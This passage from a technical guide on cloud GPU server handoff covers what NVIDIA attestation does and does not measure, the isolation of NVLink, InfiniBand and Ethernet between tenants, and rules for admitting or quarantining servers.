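Attestation doesn't check the part of the driver that runs on the host, although the manifest for the driver suggests that it does. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer reported compiling and loading a modified kernel driver and still passing the check against NVIDIA's manifests. The developer had expected the manifest to contain hashes of the driver's own files.

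A reply in the thread explained that the report covers the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." The "driver" measurements describe what the driver delivers to the GPU, which changes between driver releases.

The way NVIDIA packages the driver makes the result less surprising. According to Gu and colleagues, the driver's source code includes the first code for the GPU System Processor as a prebuilt binary file. The rest of that processor's firmware is a separate file in a system directory. A developer can therefore change the surrounding kernel driver and still send the GPU the same signed firmware, so the GPU's measurements of what it receives still match.

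A malicious kernel driver could do a lot of damage even if the GPU's report is clean. In confidential computing mode, the driver negotiates the keys that protect data on its way to the GPU, so a modified driver could leak them. Outside that mode, the driver can see the commands and data that pass through it, and could alter them. A malicious driver can't forge the GPU's signature, but it could withhold the report, or substitute another GPU's report if the operator doesn't check identifiers.

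The host's own checks have to cover the driver. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor's attestation should include the image that contains the driver. On a physical server, the operator can start a discovery image with an approved driver and use the TPM registers to confirm that the server started that image. NICo's check can confirm this if the operator has selected the registers that cover the whole image.

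Those measurements stop at startup unless something extends them to files that load later. The developer suggested two Linux features that can help. With dm-verity, the system checks each block of a read-only disk against a tree of hashes. The top hash represents all the others, so measuring it at startup covers the whole disk. IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture) records a hash of a file, such as a driver, when the system loads it. On a server with a TPM, IMA can add each hash to a register.

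None of this covers a driver that a bare-metal tenant installs after the handoff, which the tenant has to check.

GPU and host results can also differ. In the thread about AMD processors mentioned above, the H100 passed its certificate and nonce checks, but the processor failed attestation. A server in that condition shouldn't pass overall. Intel likewise prefers a combined check, because a GPU alone doesn't make a complete confidential computing system.

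### The mismatch at index 9

A mismatch can be hard to interpret, as a case from early 2026 shows. *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot* (lripoll96, 2026), issue 132 in NVIDIA's nvtrust GitHub repository, describes H100 GPUs that repeatedly failed attestation for a Google Cloud customer. The GPUs were in confidential virtual machines with Intel processors. The customer was using spot instances, which are cheaper because Google can reclaim them.

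| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2026 | The machine rebooted | Failed at index 9; passed after a full stop and start |
| 1 March 2026, 17:19 UTC | Fresh start | Passed |
| 2 March 2026, 12:01 UTC | Automatic reboot | Failed at index 9 again |

In the failing report, only the measurement at index 9, which the result labelled "Firmware", differed from its reference value. The signature and nonce were correct, the certificates were valid, and the verifier had found the right manifests for driver 580.126.09 and VBIOS 96.00.CF.00.01. Confidential computing was on, in production mode. Further reboots didn't help, but stopping the virtual machine completely and starting it again did.

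The pattern of failures makes altered firmware an unlikely explanation. The failures followed reboots, whether the customer or Google had started them, and the wrong value was the same on both dates. Random corruption would normally give a different value each time, and a deliberate change would have had to reappear in the same form after a clean start.

An incomplete reset would be a better explanation. The GPU stores at least some measurements in registers that work like those of a TPM. If a reboot reloaded the firmware without resetting the register, the GPU would add the same measurement to it twice. In the toy hash from the TPM example, a measurement of 4 gives 16 after one load and 27 after two. The second value is wrong but repeatable. Nobody has confirmed that this happened at index 9. Rebooting twice would test the idea, because a third load should produce a different value (95 in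 the toy version).

The recovery is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the passing report might have come from a different GPU than the one that failed. When a customer stops and restarts a cloud machine, the cloud may assign different hardware. Comparing the GPUs' unique identifiers before and after the restart would show whether the GPU had changed, but lripoll96's extract from the claims doesn't include them.

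The customer asked NVIDIA what index 9 measures and received no answer in the issue. NVIDIA's GPU manifests give the measurements generic numbered names, so a user can see that one differs but not which firmware or setting it describes. NVIDIA does publish a description of each index for its ConnectX-8 network card. A similar list for GPUs would help operators distinguish a failed reset from a changed security controller.

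The VBIOS on Google's machines also appears to be older than 96.00.D9.00, the minimum for H100 GPUs in NVIDIA's release notes for confidential computing on its 580 series of drivers. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same VBIOS passed after each fresh start.

The main lesson for a handoff is to turn the server off completely before checking its GPUs, because a restart, which NICo normally uses between tenants, may leave some GPU state in place. If a GPU that failed earlier passes after a full shutdown, and the failure matches a documented pattern like this one, the operator can reasonably readmit it and keep both reports. If it fails again, it should stay out of service. Tenants can't always do this themselves, since Google doesn't let customers reset a GPU from inside the virtual machine.

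Memory repairs on Hopper GPUs, described earlier, cause a different kind of false alarm. They change fuses permanently, so cutting the power doesn't clear the mismatch. NVIDIA lists five affected driver versions, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, and a newer driver fixes the problem. An operator who sees a persistent mismatch with one of those drivers should upgrade before discarding the GPU.

### Which NVIDIA GPUs can attest

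Useful attestation starts with the Hopper generation. A late-2024 reply in the forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* described support in the previous generation, Ampere, as a proof of concept and Hopper as effectively the only choice. Blackwell now supports attestation too. Intel lists the H100 and B200 as supported, and its software for collecting reports also covers the H200 and B100. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on attestation from an A100, which is an Ampere GPU.

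Tenants on bare metal normally use GPUs with confidential computing mode off, so it matters whether attestation requires that mode. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's instructions for its attestation software required a GPU connected to a confidential virtual machine. The current edition also describes "general GPU attestation" outside that mode, which needs only a supported GPU and one of two software libraries to collect the report. NVIDIA released version 1.0.0 of the software only in January 2026, and version 1.2.0 in March.

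The mode is therefore no longer required in principle. However, NVIDIA's instructions don't name the GPUs that qualify, and a GPU's measurements might differ with the mode off. Before relying on the check, an operator should run it on a clean server of each model, in the mode that tenants will use, and confirm that it passes consistently. If it doesn't, the operator could turn confidential computing on for the check and off again afterwards. That requires a processor that supports confidential virtual machines, and it lengthens the handoff.

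A change of mode may not take effect immediately. NVIDIA's patents describe storing the setting in a chip on the GPU board and applying it only after the next reset. A tenant with administrator access to the host could change the setting shortly before leaving, and the change might take effect only when the server restarts for someone else. The operator should reset the GPU before reading the mode and again after changing it. NVIDIA's list of GPU claims doesn't include whether the mode is on, so the operator has to record that separately.

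In confidential computing mode, a GPU that passes attestation still doesn't accept work until it is marked as ready. Software that sets the ready state without reading the attestation result would put a failed GPU into use, so an auditor should look at how the operator ties the ready state to that result.

The mode also helps at handoff by limiting what the host can reach. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million locations in the address range that contains an H100's control registers. With the mode off, 7.94% returned a non-zero value, compared with only 1,042 locations, or about 0.02%, with it on. They couldn't determine what all of those are for and called on NVIDIA to explain them.

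SEC2 can also trigger a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes GPU memory before the rest of the server can access it. NICo's cleanup reports don't mention clearing GPU memory. The reset is more convincing than an ordinary program that overwrites whatever memory it can reach. The evidence of routine erasure during a tenancy is weaker. The researchers found that a malicious host could tamper with the signals SEC2 uses to mark an erasure as complete, because they were unprotected.

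For A100s and older cards, an operator has to combine several weaker measures:

- **Reinstall the VBIOS.** The operator writes NVIDIA's approved version at every bare-metal handoff, from a discovery image that the tenant never controlled.
- **Read it back.** Comparing the flash contents with those of a trusted card of the same model can catch a failed write or a simple alteration. The GPU supplies the data, though, so compromised firmware might supply a clean copy.
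- **Read the chip directly.** An external device can read the flash without the GPU's help. This takes a technician and may mean removing the card, so it makes sense mainly after a suspicious tenancy.
- **Limit access.** The operator can rent the cards only through containers that use its own driver, which gives tenants far fewer ways to reach the firmware.

An operator with both old and new GPUs could reserve bare metal and customers with valuable models for the GPUs that can attest, and use the older ones for containers. It should also tell tenants which kind they are getting, because "we verify GPU firmware" can mean checking a signed report on an H100 but little more than reading a version number on an A100.

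### Accelerators from other makers

Tenants generally have less evidence for checking accelerators from other companies. AMD's Instinct GPUs have a security processor that validates and loads firmware for their other controllers, and AMD's management software lists the installed versions. An operator can compare that list with a baseline, although matching version numbers don't prove that the firmware is unmodified. A buyer should ask whether the Instinct model can sign its measurements together with a verifier's nonce, and whether AMD publishes reference values for them. AMD's MA35D video card, for example, reports measurements but doesn't sign them.

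Some mobile GPUs lack even a signature check on the firmware that the driver loads. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) proposes one for Arm's Mali GPUs that would also reject older versions and lock the firmware in memory after checking it. The prototype blocked altered firmware and added 1.34 milliseconds on average, but it ran in emulation, so the result doesn't show how the design would perform on a real GPU.

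Tenants usually rent Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips from the companies that designed them, so they can't compare the operator's result with reference values from an independent manufacturer. The two companies' server security chips and Google's attestation design, described earlier, are good reasons to expect careful handling, but they don't give tenants a signed report from the accelerator to check.

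Amazon lets customers attest the software image that a virtual server started from, using a virtual TPM. If the image contains the Trainium driver, the attestation can identify the driver, which NVIDIA's GPU attestation omits. It doesn't identify the firmware on the Trainium chip. A tenant who needs assurance about that firmware should ask Amazon how it checks the chip between customers and whether an outside auditor has examined the process. Tenants who use Google's TPUs should ask Google the same questions.

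## Checking the links between GPUs and their configuration

A GPU's signed attestation report covers the firmware inside that GPU, not the routes that carry data out of it, so a GPU can pass attestation while still connected to another customer's work. For example, if an operator moves four GPUs to a new tenant and leaves an old route in place, the tenant's data can leak even though all four GPUs pass attestation.

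Data leaves a GPU over NVLink or through a network card. NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, lets one GPU read and write another's memory. Network cards connect to other servers over InfiniBand or Ethernet. Software settings keep tenants apart on all of these links, so the operator has to clear and check those settings at handoff too.

### NVLink inside a server

An eight-GPU H100 server connects its GPUs through four NVSwitch chips, and a B300 server uses two. A program called Fabric Manager sets up the connections. On H100 and older systems, it programs the switches' routes itself, according to NVIDIA's guide (2019), which now also covers the B300. On B200 and B300 systems, a companion program, the NVLink Subnet Manager, fills in the switches' routing tables. Fabric Manager handles the GPUs' side of the connections and the partitions, which are groups of GPUs that may exchange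 data over NVLink.

A bare-metal tenant normally has all eight GPUs in a server and runs Fabric Manager on the host. A wrong route inside that server can break the tenant's jobs, but it can't affect another customer, because no other customer has a GPU there. Reinstalling the operating system replaces Fabric Manager, and cutting the power clears the routes.

The risk is greater when the operator divides a server between virtual machines. The B200 comes only as a module on a shared board, as the cloud operator Ubicloud points out, so renting out fewer than eight means dividing the NVLinks or switching some off. In the arrangement that NVIDIA recommends, Fabric Manager runs in a separate virtual machine that the operator controls. For H100 and later GPUs, the sequence is:

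1. The operator chooses a partition and has Fabric Manager activate it. The switches then deny access to GPUs outside the partition.
2. The tenant's virtual machine starts with those GPUs.
3. When the rental ends, the operator shuts down the virtual machine and deactivates the partition, which disables its routes.
4. The operator resets the GPUs, unless the shutdown has already done so.

Fabric Manager keeps its options in a configuration file and some recovery information in a state file, but the live routes are in the hardware. The switches therefore keep forwarding data after Fabric Manager stops, and shutting down its virtual machine doesn't close any partitions. After a restart, the operator has to give Fabric Manager a list of the active partitions, and an error in that list could make its records inconsistent with the switches.

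NVIDIA's nvswitch-audit tool reads the switches' routing tables and counts the NVLinks between each pair of GPUs. NVIDIA recommends running it whenever a partition opens or closes. If an operator splits an eight-GPU A100 server into two groups of four, the 12 pairs within the groups should each have 12 links, and the 16 pairs that span the two groups should have none.

The tool doesn't work on B200 or B300 systems. Operators of those systems can query Fabric Manager for the active partitions, but that is a weaker check than reading the routes from the hardware.

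Starting with the H100, GPUs in a tenant's virtual machine also send special packets over NVLink to the operator's Fabric Manager to configure features while a job runs. This gives the tenant a channel to that program throughout the rental, so the operator should include Fabric Manager in its baseline and update it promptly.

### NVLink across a rack

In a GB200 rack, NVLink connects up to 72 GPUs across many servers, so a tenant who rents a whole physical server can still share NVLink with other tenants. According to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, the default partition lets every GPU in the connected group communicate. If two tenants share a rack and nobody has created separate partitions, nothing in the NVLink settings keeps them apart. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management*, a GPU can belong to only one partition at a time.

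NICo manages these partitions through NMX-C, the rack's NVLink controller. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning*, a tenant requests a "logical" partition and NICo creates the physical one. By default, NICo checks every 60 seconds that the physical partitions match what tenants have requested, and corrects any that don't. To reduce the load on NMX-C, it skips racks whose records in its own database haven't changed, but it still fully checks each rack every ten minutes. If an intruder changed a partition directly in NMX-C, NICo might not detect the change for about ten minutes. Operators can turn off the skipping.

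When a tenant releases a server, NICo deletes the tenant's NVLink settings from its database and removes the GPUs from their partitions. The machine's NVLink record should then show no assignment within one or two passes. NICo also counts the changes it makes to partitions. NVIDIA treats any changes while the site is in a steady state as an anomaly, so an auditor who finds them should ask what caused them.

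The operator has to check isolation on both Ethernet and NVLink, because systems on separate Ethernet networks may still share NVLink. NICo deliberately allows several virtual private clouds (a tenant's isolated networks) to use the same NVLink logical partition.

### InfiniBand and Ethernet

On InfiniBand, NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) assigns the partition keys that separate tenants and passes them to the network's subnet manager in a file that administrators can't edit by hand. By default, UFM puts every server port in one partition with full membership, according to NVIDIA's *Partitioning*. As with NVLink, tenants are therefore not separated until someone configures the network.

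NVIDIA has since added security profiles to UFM that turn on several protections together. The "General" profile is for a single tenant. "Bare Metal Cloud" isolates tenants with partition keys, and "Secured Bare Metal Cloud" also protects the network's management messages with separate keys and limits the rate of those messages. An auditor can learn a lot by asking which profile is in use.

On Ethernet, the DPU handles most of the isolation between tenants. Each virtual private cloud has its own routing table on the DPU, and filters block tenant traffic to the operator's management networks, according to NVIDIA's *Network Isolation*. NVIDIA's *DPU Lifecycle Management* describes how an agent on the DPU fetches the intended settings from NICo, applies them, and reports which version it applied. Because NICo holds the intended settings, it can rebuild them after a DPU is reinstalled, and NVIDIA's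 *DPU Configuration* lists precise reporting of stale settings among the design goals. If the agent stops reporting, NICo raises an alert, according to NVIDIA's *Stuck in Waiting for Network Config and DPU Health*.

| Link | Who sets the boundary | Where the setting is | How to clear it | How to read it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink in a shared eight-GPU server | Operator, through Fabric Manager | Routing tables in the switches and GPUs | Deactivate the partition and reset the GPUs | nvswitch-audit on older systems; Fabric Manager's partition list on B200 and B300 |
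| NVLink in a GB200 rack | NICo, at the tenant's request | NICo's database and NMX-C | NICo removes the GPUs from the partition | NICo's NVLink record for the machine |
| InfiniBand | NICo, through UFM | UFM and the subnet manager's file | Remove the port from the tenant's partition | UFM's list of partitions and ports |
| Ethernet | NICo, through the DPU agent | NICo's database and the DPU | Apply the operator's isolated network settings | The version and health that the agent reports |

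Correct network settings may not keep tenants separate if a job uses the wrong network card. Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric for Multitenancy* gives an example in which two cards connect to different tenants' routing tables. A setting in the job selects the card, and if that setting is missing, the first tenant's traffic can leave through the second tenant's network. The operator shouldn't rely on tenants to set this correctly, and can avoid the problem by giving each tenant access only to its own cards.

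### What a switch tray can prove

A GB200 rack's NVSwitches are in switch trays, each with its own processor, BMC and operating system (NVOS). Root-of-trust chips sign measurements of the firmware for the BMC, a programmable chip, the processor's UEFI and both NVSwitches. According to NVIDIA, each report covers both stored copies of the component's firmware and the two regions where the root-of-trust chip stores its own firmware, so the verifier can also check the chip that does the measuring.

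A TPM in the tray measures the NVOS bootloaders and some UEFI settings. The verifier has to request these measurements over the switch's management network, so a check that uses only the BMC misses them.

Healthy trays can fail during an update, for reasons that NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* explains:

- **The NVSwitches have different versions.** NVIDIA publishes one set of reference values for both. If only one switch has the new firmware, the pair matches neither the old set nor the new one.
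- **The stored copies differ.** The reference file gives the same value for both copies of a component's firmware. The check fails if the main copy is new and the backup is still old.
- **Someone has updated the BMC alone.** The BMC's update package includes firmware for the programmable chip, and its reference file covers both. The operator has to update them together, unless the old and new packages contain the same firmware for the programmable chip.

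The operator should finish the update, wait for the second copy, and test again. If a backup copy still doesn't match, the cause could be an interrupted update or an old image that someone left there deliberately. The tray should stay out of service until the operator knows which.

A tray with approved firmware could pass attestation while connecting a tenant's GPUs to the wrong partition. NVIDIA's list of what the tray attests includes no routing tables or partition settings. The software that controls the rack's partitions runs on one of these switches, but the signed evidence about NVOS covers only its bootloaders.

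### What a B300 tenant could not verify

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found the same gap in an eight-GPU B300 server. They partitioned the server and ran confidential virtual machines on the partitions using Intel TDX, the processor feature that encrypts a virtual machine's memory and isolates it from the operator. Fabric Manager ran on the operator's side.

The tenant could verify the processor's evidence, the GPUs' signed reports, and whether the GPUs were in confidential computing mode and ready. It could also see the layout and health of its NVLink connections. But the signed evidence did not identify the Fabric Manager program, its configuration, or the switches' routing tables, so the tenant had to trust the operator for all three.

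In the tests, two tenants with two GPUs each ran at the same time, and each saw only its own GPUs. This is encouraging, but a failed attempt to reach another tenant's GPU would be stronger evidence of isolation. Data moved between GPUs inside one tenant's partition at 510 GB/s. Four-GPU partitions started correctly, but the researchers didn't run a GPU workload on them. A bug that left old partition information in Fabric Manager prevented the eight-GPU workload test. Checks between tenants need to detect this kind of stale information.

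NVLink encryption reduces the harm from a wrong route. In the two-GPU test, both GPUs reported that their NVLink traffic was encrypted, so data sent to the wrong place should be unreadable there. But encryption doesn't show the tenant where the data went, and a bad route can still stop a job. Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can attest and having it sign the routes.

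The study mainly concerns performance. Yin and Wang tested the B300 server, a machine with two RTX Pro 6000 GPUs (which have no NVLink), and a single H200 for comparison. Confidential computing hardly slowed the GPUs themselves. A large matrix multiplication on the B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed.

Moving data between the virtual machine and the GPU was much slower. Transfer speed to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 GB/s because copies that normally overlap had to pass through an encrypted channel one at a time. In heavily loaded tests on the B300, language models lost 13% to 28% of their throughput, while a lightly loaded server lost about 1%. When a server had to restore saved data before answering, the wait for the first output rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds.

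Much of this loss came from software written for ordinary GPUs. Changing one scheduling option recovered 57% of the lost throughput in one test. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one designed for confidential computing, so a new tenant could start work much sooner. Most of the B300 figures come from single runs because the researchers had the server for a limited time, so the large effects are more reliable than the exact percentages.

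### Three multi-GPU arrangements

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures the performance overhead more systematically. It tests each workload with confidential computing on and off, using one server with eight B200 GPUs. The table combines these results with Yin and Wang's comparison of the modes.

| Mode | What the tenant rents | What it assumes about NVLink | Measured cost on B200 |
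|---|---|---|---|
| Single-GPU confidential mode | One GPU | The tenant has no NVLink connection to other GPUs | Under 1% with modified software; 34–39% for one model on standard software |
| Protected PCIe, on Hopper | All the GPUs in a server | The links belong to this tenant alone | Not measured, since the B200 is a Blackwell GPU |
| Shared-fabric partitions, on Blackwell | One, two, four or eight GPUs | The operator's software keeps the partitions apart | About 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight when serving a model; 10–13% for most training |

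NVIDIA's Protected PCIe passes a whole group of GPUs and switches to one virtual machine. This wastes capacity if a tenant needs only two GPUs, but the tenant has to trust less, because Fabric Manager runs inside that virtual machine and the tenant can include it in the software that the processor attests. Where Fabric Manager runs depends on the GPU generation, according to a reply to zjeff in *After launched the 8 gpu tdx vm, nvswitch raise error*, so tenants need to know its location before they decide how much an attestation result covers.

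Some of NVIDIA's confidential computing software doesn't support shared partitions. For confidential containers on a server with NVSwitches, the operator must assign all of the server's GPUs and NVSwitches to a single virtual machine, according to NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support*.

Most of the slowdown from sharing comes from encrypting NVLink. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced bandwidth between GPUs by 11% to 18%, depending on the method of transfer, and made small writes about four times slower. Training slows down more than serving because the GPUs exchange data constantly. One training run in an 8-bit number format took 24% longer. The mode also blocks direct transfers between network cards and GPU memory, which would affect training across several servers, but the benchmark didn't measure that.

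These results are compatible with the larger losses Yin and Wang reported. Standard software also lost 30% to 40% in the B200 tests, and the low figures depend on changes that the frameworks hadn't yet adopted by default. Both pairs of researchers work for confidential computing companies, which have an interest in showing that the overhead is manageable. The B200 benchmark also left out the time for attestation and starting a confidential virtual machine, so an operator has to measure how much time these add to a handoff.

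Earlier workloads could leave a GPU in a state that reduced its speed. An early test showed a 16% slowdown on a workload whose true slowdown was 2%, and restarting the server fixed the problem. At any handoff, an operator who compares a GPU's speed with the baseline should therefore do so after restarting the server.

NVIDIA said in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing to a whole rack, protecting data on the processors, the GPUs and the NVLink connections between them. A tenant could then treat the rack as one protected system. To close the gap that Yin and Wang found, the rack's attestation would also have to identify the routes in force and the software that controls the partitions. A tenant considering such a rack should ask for a sample attestation report and check that it includes both.

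### Comparing settings and testing the links

An operator that lacks signed evidence about the routes can still compare the settings it intended with those in force. NICo does this for NVLink, InfiniBand and Ethernet. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Integrations*, it records an intended and an observed state for each connection and tries to correct any difference. NICo also waits for a released server to leave the tenant's networks, which prevents a "ghost instance", a server that stays connected after the tenant believes it is gone.

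If a network fault makes that wait impossible, an alert has to keep other tenants off the server. A forced deletion skips the normal release steps, and NICo needs special code to detach the server from each network, so the operator should check UFM and NMX-C afterwards for anything left behind.

The comparison depends on the accuracy of the DPU agents' reports, since NICo does not independently verify what the hardware forwards. NVIDIA warns that if a DPU fails to apply the operator's isolated settings, its report about the old tenant's network can disappear while the old settings remain. NICo therefore doesn't treat a missing report as proof of removal, and waits for the DPU to confirm the new version.

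Trying to send data over the links is a better test, because a leftover route will carry data whatever the agent reports. The operator needs the server it is about to hand over and a probe machine that acts as another tenant.

1. The operator puts both machines in the same partition and confirms that they can communicate. Without this step, a broken cable would look like good isolation.
2. It moves them to separate partitions, with the settings they would have during a rental.
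3. It tries every connection in both directions. Over NVLink, it attempts to copy memory between GPUs in different partitions. Over InfiniBand and Ethernet, it tries every network card, and it also tries to reach the BMCs and the management network from the server.
4. All these attempts should fail. If one succeeds, the operator holds the server and looks for the route.
5. Finally, it confirms that connections within the new tenant's own partition work.

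A script can test all 64 pairs of network cards between two servers with eight cards each, which takes 128 attempts if the operator tests both directions. The probe is most useful in the previous tenant's partition, where a forgotten connection is most likely. The operator should run it there only after the tenant has released all its machines, to avoid putting a probe among a customer's running servers.

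These tests work well for finding leftover settings, but they are less likely to catch an intruder who has set a switch to send copies of the traffic to one chosen address, since the probe has a different address. To guard against that, the operator has to restrict who can log in to Fabric Manager, UFM and NMX-C, and keep a log of changes on a machine that those people can't alter.

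## Deciding whether to hand the server over

After cleaning a server, collecting its signed reports and testing its network connections, an operator must use dozens of results to decide whether to hand it over. The safest rule is that every required check must pass. If the operator added the results into a score, seven good GPUs could outweigh one altered BMC, even though an attacker may need only the BMC to reach the next tenant's model.

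NICo works roughly this way. According to NVIDIA's *Health Checks and Health Aggregation*, it merges reports from its tools, and a single alert with the label "PreventAllocations" makes a server unavailable to tenants. The built-in tests in NVIDIA's *Machine Validation* mostly check that the hardware works, with stress tests and benchmarks for GPUs, processors, memory and drives. Site administrators can add their own scripts, so an operator could write one that sends GPU attestation reports to a verifier and fails if the verifier rejects them.

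| Result | Decision | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pass: every required result is present, recent and correct | Admit | Hands over the server before the results expire |
| Approved exception: a known difference with a harmless cause | Admit | Records the reason, the approver and an end date, and tells the tenant |
| Missing report | Retry, then quarantine | Sets a time limit, then finds out whether the device, the network or the verifier failed |
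| Stale report | Retry, then quarantine | Asks for a new report with a new nonce |
| Version mismatch | Quarantine | Reinstalls the whole approved bundle and runs every check again |
| Unexplained measurement | Quarantine, then replace | Saves the report, cuts the power and tests again; replaces the component if the mismatch persists |

In NICo, a quarantine blocks a server's network traffic and keeps tenants off the server until an administrator lifts the quarantine. A waiting tenant can have a different server in the meantime.

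### Why a missing result isn't a pass

If silence counted as a pass, an attacker could get through simply by blocking the check, as in the faked outage described earlier.

A system that looks only for alerts can mistake a check that never ran for one that passed, because neither produces an alert. NVIDIA's *Health probe IDs* distinguishes "HeartbeatTimeout", which can mean that a DPU's data is out of date, from "MissingReport", which means that no data ever arrived. "MissingReport" doesn't affect whether a server moves to its next state, so an operator can't rely on it to hold a server back.

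Tests can also be skipped without anyone noticing. NICo's routine validation skips any test that an administrator hasn't marked as verified, and editing a test can remove that mark. An operator who fixes a typo in an attestation script might therefore stop it from running. Operators can catch this by keeping a list of required checks and requiring a recorded success for each one. This is practical because NICo's health reports have a field for successes as well as alerts.

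Administrators can also overrule the checks. One kind of override replaces all of NICo's own alerts, and if the replacement list is empty, NICo treats the server as fully healthy. If an administrator added such an override because of a faulty fan sensor and forgot to remove it, it could hide a serious failure months later. Targeted instance creation can also place a tenant on a server despite a "PreventAllocations" alert, according to NVIDIA's *Health Alert Classifications*.

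NVIDIA's *Health Alerts and Overrides* tells operators to give a reason for every override, never to use one to bypass an unknown hardware or DPU failure, and to remove temporary ones when the incident closes. An auditor should ask which overrides were in force at handoff.

### Who should check the evidence

The verifier can belong to the operator, a manufacturer, another company or the tenant.

| Verifier | Whom the tenant has to trust | If the verifier is down | What the tenant learns |
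|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The operator's staff, software and approval rules, and the device makers | New servers wait | Whatever the operator shares |
| NVIDIA's remote service | NVIDIA, for the GPU, the reference values and the verdict | No result, so new servers wait | A signed result for each GPU |
| Local verifier | Whoever runs it, and NVIDIA for the GPU and the reference values | Whoever runs it can start another copy, which still needs reference values and revocation data | Full details, if the tenant runs it |
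| Intel Trust Authority | Intel and NVIDIA | No result, so new servers wait | One signed result covering the processor and the GPUs |
| Tenant | The device makers, and the operator for physical security | The tenant has to restore it | All the evidence, judged by the tenant's own rules |

The operator has to check every server because a compromised one threatens the rest of the site, but tenants have to take the operator's conclusion on trust. NICo shows tenants a filtered view of a server's health information, and an alert can include a separate message written for them.

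NVIDIA's remote service gives the tenant a signed result that the operator can't alter. According to NVIDIA, the service runs in a protected environment that can itself attest. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* gives the service the highest security rating of its three options, but NVIDIA is rating its own product. The service helps a lot if the tenant is mainly worried about the operator, but none of the options helps much if the tenant is worried about NVIDIA, since NVIDIA makes the GPU and publishes the reference values.

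Local verification still needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data, so the same comparison is misleading when it credits local verification with "zero network dependencies after setup". For sites without an internet connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of both on the customer's premises and requires an agreement with NVIDIA. Whoever controls those copies could keep an old revocation answer in use, so the operator needs to limit how old the copies can be.

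NVIDIA's local verifier can also collect and check the evidence on the same machine. For a handoff, a separate machine should check the evidence, for the same reason that a server's BMC shouldn't run the verifier.

By default, Intel Trust Authority forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service and includes NVIDIA's answer in its own signed result, so the combined result is less independent than it seems.

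A tenant can also run a verifier. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and NVIDIA, list a private verification service built by the customer as one option for Intel processors. For valuable work, it is best for the operator to verify the server before offering it, and for the tenant, or a service the tenant has chosen, to verify it again before loading anything secret.

### Bolted, an early design for tenants

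In 2019, the year of the Cloudborne disclosure, *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues) presented Bolted, a design that lets tenants check the physical servers they rent. The provider does little more than connect and isolate the servers, and a tenant who wants more control can run everything else.

1. The tenant requests a server, and the provider puts it in an "airlock", a network where it can reach only the services that check and prepare it. Servers in the airlock can't reach each other, so a compromised one can't infect the next.
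2. The server runs LinuxBoot, a small open-source replacement for much of the UEFI firmware, and a program that collects signed measurements from the TPM.
3. The tenant's verifier compares the measurements with the tenant's list of approved values.
4. A server that passes joins the tenant's network and receives the operating system and the keys for encrypted storage and networking. One that fails goes to a rejected pool, cut off from the rest of the cloud.

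The provider publishes the key of each server's TPM, so the tenant can confirm that the server it is checking is the one it reserved. The tenant can also compile LinuxBoot from source and check that the server's measurement matches the result. The tenant then doesn't have to trust the provider about that firmware, but the provider still supplies the expected values for any manufacturer's firmware that LinuxBoot can't replace.

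Bolted took about three minutes to allocate and prepare a server, and attestation increased preparation time by roughly 25%. With full encryption, data-heavy applications slowed by around 30%, while many others hardly slowed. The 16-server test cluster had no TPM chips, so the researchers emulated them in software with realistic delays.

Bolted's main gap was the firmware on GPUs, network cards and other attached devices. In 2019 these devices had no standard way to attest to an outside party, and Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that malware in that firmware could compromise a server. SPDM and GPU attestation now fill part of the gap, so an operator building an airlock today could require reports from those devices too. Bolted's guarantee that memory would be cleared between tenants also depended on the provider being unable to rewrite the firmware through the BMC.

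### Tying the result to one job

A passing result is of little use if it came from a different server or was produced last week. The operator or tenant can tie a result to a particular job as follows.

1. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to servers, lists the devices that the job will use. The list includes the identity of each server's TPM, GPUs, network cards and DPU.
2. The verifier creates a random value and combines it with the job's number and the device list to make the nonce:

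   nonce = SHA-256(random value, job number, device list)

3. Every device signs a report containing that nonce. The verifier checks that each device on the list appears exactly once and that no others appear.
4. The verifier signs a result that names the job and has an expiry time.
5. A key service checks the result and releases the keys that decrypt the model or data.

SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, the nonce size that NVIDIA's GPUs expect. One nonce can cover several GPUs, as in Intel's sample result, where two GPUs have the same nonce but different identifiers.

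The time limit should be short, perhaps an hour between the check and the start of the job. A restart, GPU reset or driver reload should invalidate the result immediately. When NICo combines several health reports, it gives the combined report the timestamp of the oldest one, and a verifier should do the same. Otherwise one new GPU report could make a week-old DPU report look current.

The last step enforces the check, so the key service has to run somewhere the tenant trusts. For its confidential containers, NVIDIA supports Trustee, open-source software that checks evidence and then releases secrets. NVIDIA tells users to set it up in a trusted environment. The key service should also encrypt each key so that only the machine that produced the evidence can read it.

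Participants in a joint project can use the same approach with each other. NVFlare, NVIDIA's software for training a model across several organisations, lets a participant refuse to exchange models with anyone whose attestation result doesn't meet its policy, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing*.

### Checking again during a long run

NICo doesn't attest servers while a tenant has them, and a training run can last for months, so the tenant has to arrange any further checks. These checks are most useful after a restart, a GPU reset, a driver or firmware update, or a server replacement, because each can change what is running.

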